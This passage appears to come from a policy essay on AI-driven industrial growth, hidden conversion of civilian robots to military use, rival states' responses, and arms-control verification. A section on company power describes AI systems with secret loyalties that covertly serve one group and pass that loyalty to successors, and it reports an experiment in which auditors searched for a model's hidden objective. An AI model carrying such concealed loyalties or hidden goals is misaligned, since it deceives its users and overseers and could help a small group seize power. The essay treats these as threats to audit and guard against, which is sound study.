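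At present, growth does not usually have this effect. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year and one is eight times larger, it will still be eight times larger in a century. AI and robots could change this by letting an economy turn its output into more workers, which would raise output further. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

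Suppose one country produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world produces 40. The two sides don't trade or share technology, and the leading country takes ten years to double its output for the first time.

| Year | Leading country | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so a real economy would hit some limit before then. Still, a moderate lead could become overwhelming within a few years.

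Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with, or allies who bring the total above half. America and its allies already exceed that. Davidson thinks the United States could also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. (Eight times a quarter is impossible, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's.)

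No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover how to make the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson replies that the country could separate gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade that preserved its lead. He adds that a temporary loss of output matters little once an economy doubles every year or faster.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Davidson notes that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Spies steal designs, and a foreign buyer can take a robot apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers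 are. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation there.

Davidson replies that a determined government could block enough of this trade. He thinks it would take a large, coordinated effort that many Americans would oppose, because it would make the whole world poorer, including the United States. He says it might happen if a small group seized power and aimed for dominance, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether either would work, and says this is the part of the argument he is least certain about.

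A government can't stop its own companies from selling robots abroad without telling them, and foreign customers would notice. The measures needed to keep the lead would therefore be evidence that the government intended to use it, or at least rivals would see them that way.

Economic dominance does not make conversion irrelevant either. Russia produces a small share of world output, yet its nuclear weapons still deter far richer countries. Aschenbrenner thinks a leader could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, with thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage missiles on the ground. But the leader would first have to build and test these weapons. Open growth would make that step quicker and cheaper, so rivals have reason to worry about that growth long before any robots are moved from civilian to military work. Davidson deliberately does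 not address whether rivals would use force to stop it.

### How rivals might respond

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied when a state attacks to prevent a rival from becoming stronger. They found that if everyone can see a military investment, peace prevails, because the threat of attack deters the rival from making it. If the rival can invest unseen, it is tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The other state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. They illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

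A simplified calculation shows how this could threaten an innocent AI leader. Suppose a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader is secretly converting its robots. The rival would lose 60 units if the leader were, and 10 units if it launched a preventive attack that was sure to succeed. The expected loss from waiting is 12 units, so the rival attacks, although the leader is probably innocent. If the leader could retaliate with nuclear weapons and raise the rival's loss from attacking to 100 units, the rival would not attack even if it were certain of the conversion. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an invasion is much less likely than it was in Iraq.

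Rivals could also adopt limited containment short of war. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state shares its interests. In the model, such containment can reduce the rising state's incentive to mislead the declining one about its intentions. Against an AI leader, this might mean restricting exports of precision gears and building more air defences.

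Another difficulty is that Debs and Monteiro consider power that comes from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If Davidson is right, much of an AI leader's power would come from ordinary growth. Its rivals could be certain that it had no conversion plan and still fear its growing power. To deter that growth, they would have to threaten war over civilian factories.

Inspections could provide reassurance, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. They think Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The 1922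 naval limits avoided this problem because governments could use espionage to check the construction of big warships.

Their model also shows why conversion speed matters. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will keep to a deal without inspections if

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds before the other side can react, and t is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, which the other side can use to reward compliance. G is what the cheater gains from its new arms, and k is what the attempt costs. With invented values of 20 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 11 per cent when λ is 10 per cent, or at least 57 per cent when λ is 30 per cent. When λ is 50 per cent, no deal holds even if detection is certain,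 because the cheater too often succeeds before the other side can respond.

Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small because arming normally takes long enough for others to react. A robot force that could convert to military use in weeks would make that assumption less plausible, although slow munitions production would help it hold.

The chemical industry is a problem for their theory, or at least shows that inspections can work in a large civilian industry full of secrets. Governments found ways to protect the companies being inspected. But few armies depended on chemical weapons, so inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspectors of a robot industry might learn how a country would supply its whole army.

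Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate others through AI. A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on AI training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat of sabotage alone could discourage countries from trying.

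Their proposal focuses on AI projects, where a rival would probably have to act. Data centres are few and easy to find, while a mature robot industry would have thousands of plants that could rebuild one another. A government that believed in an industrial explosion would therefore have reason to act before the robots existed, and hiding their later conversion would gain the leader nothing.

Critics object that a rival might not know when to act. Nobody has defined the point at which a large AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and the same data centre can train a customer-service assistant or a model that designs weapons. A rival may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or bomb an ordinary business if it doesn't. Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this uncertainty because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

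### When a company hides it from its own government

A company might own the robots and deceive its own government. Davidson thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the whole world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before losing that monopoly. In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns.

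Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He said he would bet against such rapid growth, but later added that it was more plausible if AI had first improved itself far beyond that level. Forethought notes that a government would have very strong security reasons to intervene, because the company could convert its industry to military use.

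A company could threaten its own country without outgrowing the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems and robots replace those soldiers and officials, a small group may need hardly anyone's consent. Davidson and his colleagues worry especially about AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but covertly serve one person or group. Such systems could pass the loyalty on to successors they design, and an army might adopt those successors without knowing about it.

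In that case the government would know exactly how many robots there were, but not whom they would obey in a crisis. The company could conceal military potential in robots the government had bought, tested and sent to its own bases.

A 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic offers some evidence on whether auditors would find a secret loyalty. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The result suggests that a government should insist on full access, though the model was far less capable than the systems Forethought has in mind and its makers weren't trying to seize power.

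Unlike a foreign inspector, a government can license a company, question its staff and examine its software without giving secrets to an enemy, so transparency conflicts much less with security. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties and rules against AI systems helping with coups. They also want governments to buy from several developers, so that no single company controls everything. These measures would not work if the government had become too dependent on the company to enforce them, or if its own leaders were part of the plot.

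### Declarations, inspections and limits

Governments could start by declaring how many robots their countries make, where they make them, and which ones their armed forces own. Rivals could check these figures against satellite images, power use and trade in parts. A false declaration would be evidence of bad faith that a rival could show to others, though even accurate declarations would not reveal a plan to convert the robots to military use. Daley considers a similar arrangement for AI itself, in which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance. He argues that advance notice is easier to agree on than a limit, because both sides can continue their work.

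Inspection would be harder because inspectors could count robots at a factory gate but would need access to the software to learn what the robots could do, and a later update could change that. The United States faced a similar problem with anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites, and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

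Older agreements suggest ways to limit what inspections reveal. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could check weapons only at designated ports. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a fixed period. These arrangements worked for tanks, aircraft and missiles, which inspectors could recognise. Daley wants new monitoring tools that would confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else, and would let the inspected country check what the tools had collected. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

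Even with better tools, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Limits on the military-only steps look more promising. Hickey likewise argues that governments should restrict weapons platforms instead of general AI models, so that they keep the models' economic benefits. Countries could agree to limit mounted weapons for general-purpose robots, stocks of munitions designed for those robots, and large live-fire trials. If each robot needed ten munitions, a limit of one million would restrict a country to 100,000 armed robots, however many civilian ones it had. To arm more, it would have to expand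 munitions production, which would give rivals warning time. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor the scarce material and leave most of the electrical industry alone.

The limits would have large gaps. They would not cover robots that carry supplies or build fortifications. They would hardly slow the arming of small drones, because soldiers can attach simple explosives near the front, as Ukrainian soldiers do. Countries also need munitions for defence, and would argue over which ones counted.

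Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour when a technology is too hard to limit. Governments might promise, for example, not to gather large numbers of robots near a disputed border. Rivals could check this without entering a factory, but they would discover a violation only once it had happened, perhaps with little time left to respond.

Every remedy needs the AI leader's consent, and Daley doubts that a leader expecting a decisive and lasting advantage would give it. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks an arms control agreement would be unstable, because a country could gain too much by breaking it. The leader would have some reason to agree if it feared sabotage or wasn't sure of staying ahead. Both are more likely early on, when nobody knows who will win. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic uncertainty caused by new leaders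 or social unrest can also make arms control possible between enemies.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from an army trying to take over a large civilian robot fleet. If thousands of warehouse robots could do reliable supply work at a base within a few weeks, hidden conversion would be much more plausible, at least for labour. If they needed months of repairs and retraining, rivals would have time to notice. Trials with armed robots would be especially useful, because current estimates of how long it would take to convert robots for combat are little better than guesses.

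Researchers could test whether auditors can find a military function hidden in a robot's software. One team could add the function, and independent auditors with different levels of access could look for it. If the auditors usually failed even with full access, inspections would offer little protection against a foreign government or a company. Researchers would have to repeat the test as AI improved, since a failure in 2027 would be weak evidence of how auditors would do in 2030.

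Production figures would help test the argument that weapons reveal the plan. A country with five million robots but suitable munitions for only 20,000 is not ready to send most of them into battle, however capable its software. If its munitions stocks grew in proportion to its robot fleet, an innocent explanation would be harder to believe.

Davidson's argument depends on how quickly rivals copy the leader. If foreign companies matched each new robot within a year, and foreign factories built most of the robots, no country would be likely to outgrow the rest. A widening gap between the leader and its rivals, especially under strict export bans, would support his argument. If rivals began stockpiling weapons or threatening sabotage when the leader built its first million civilian robots, that would show they had decided not to wait for proof of conversion.
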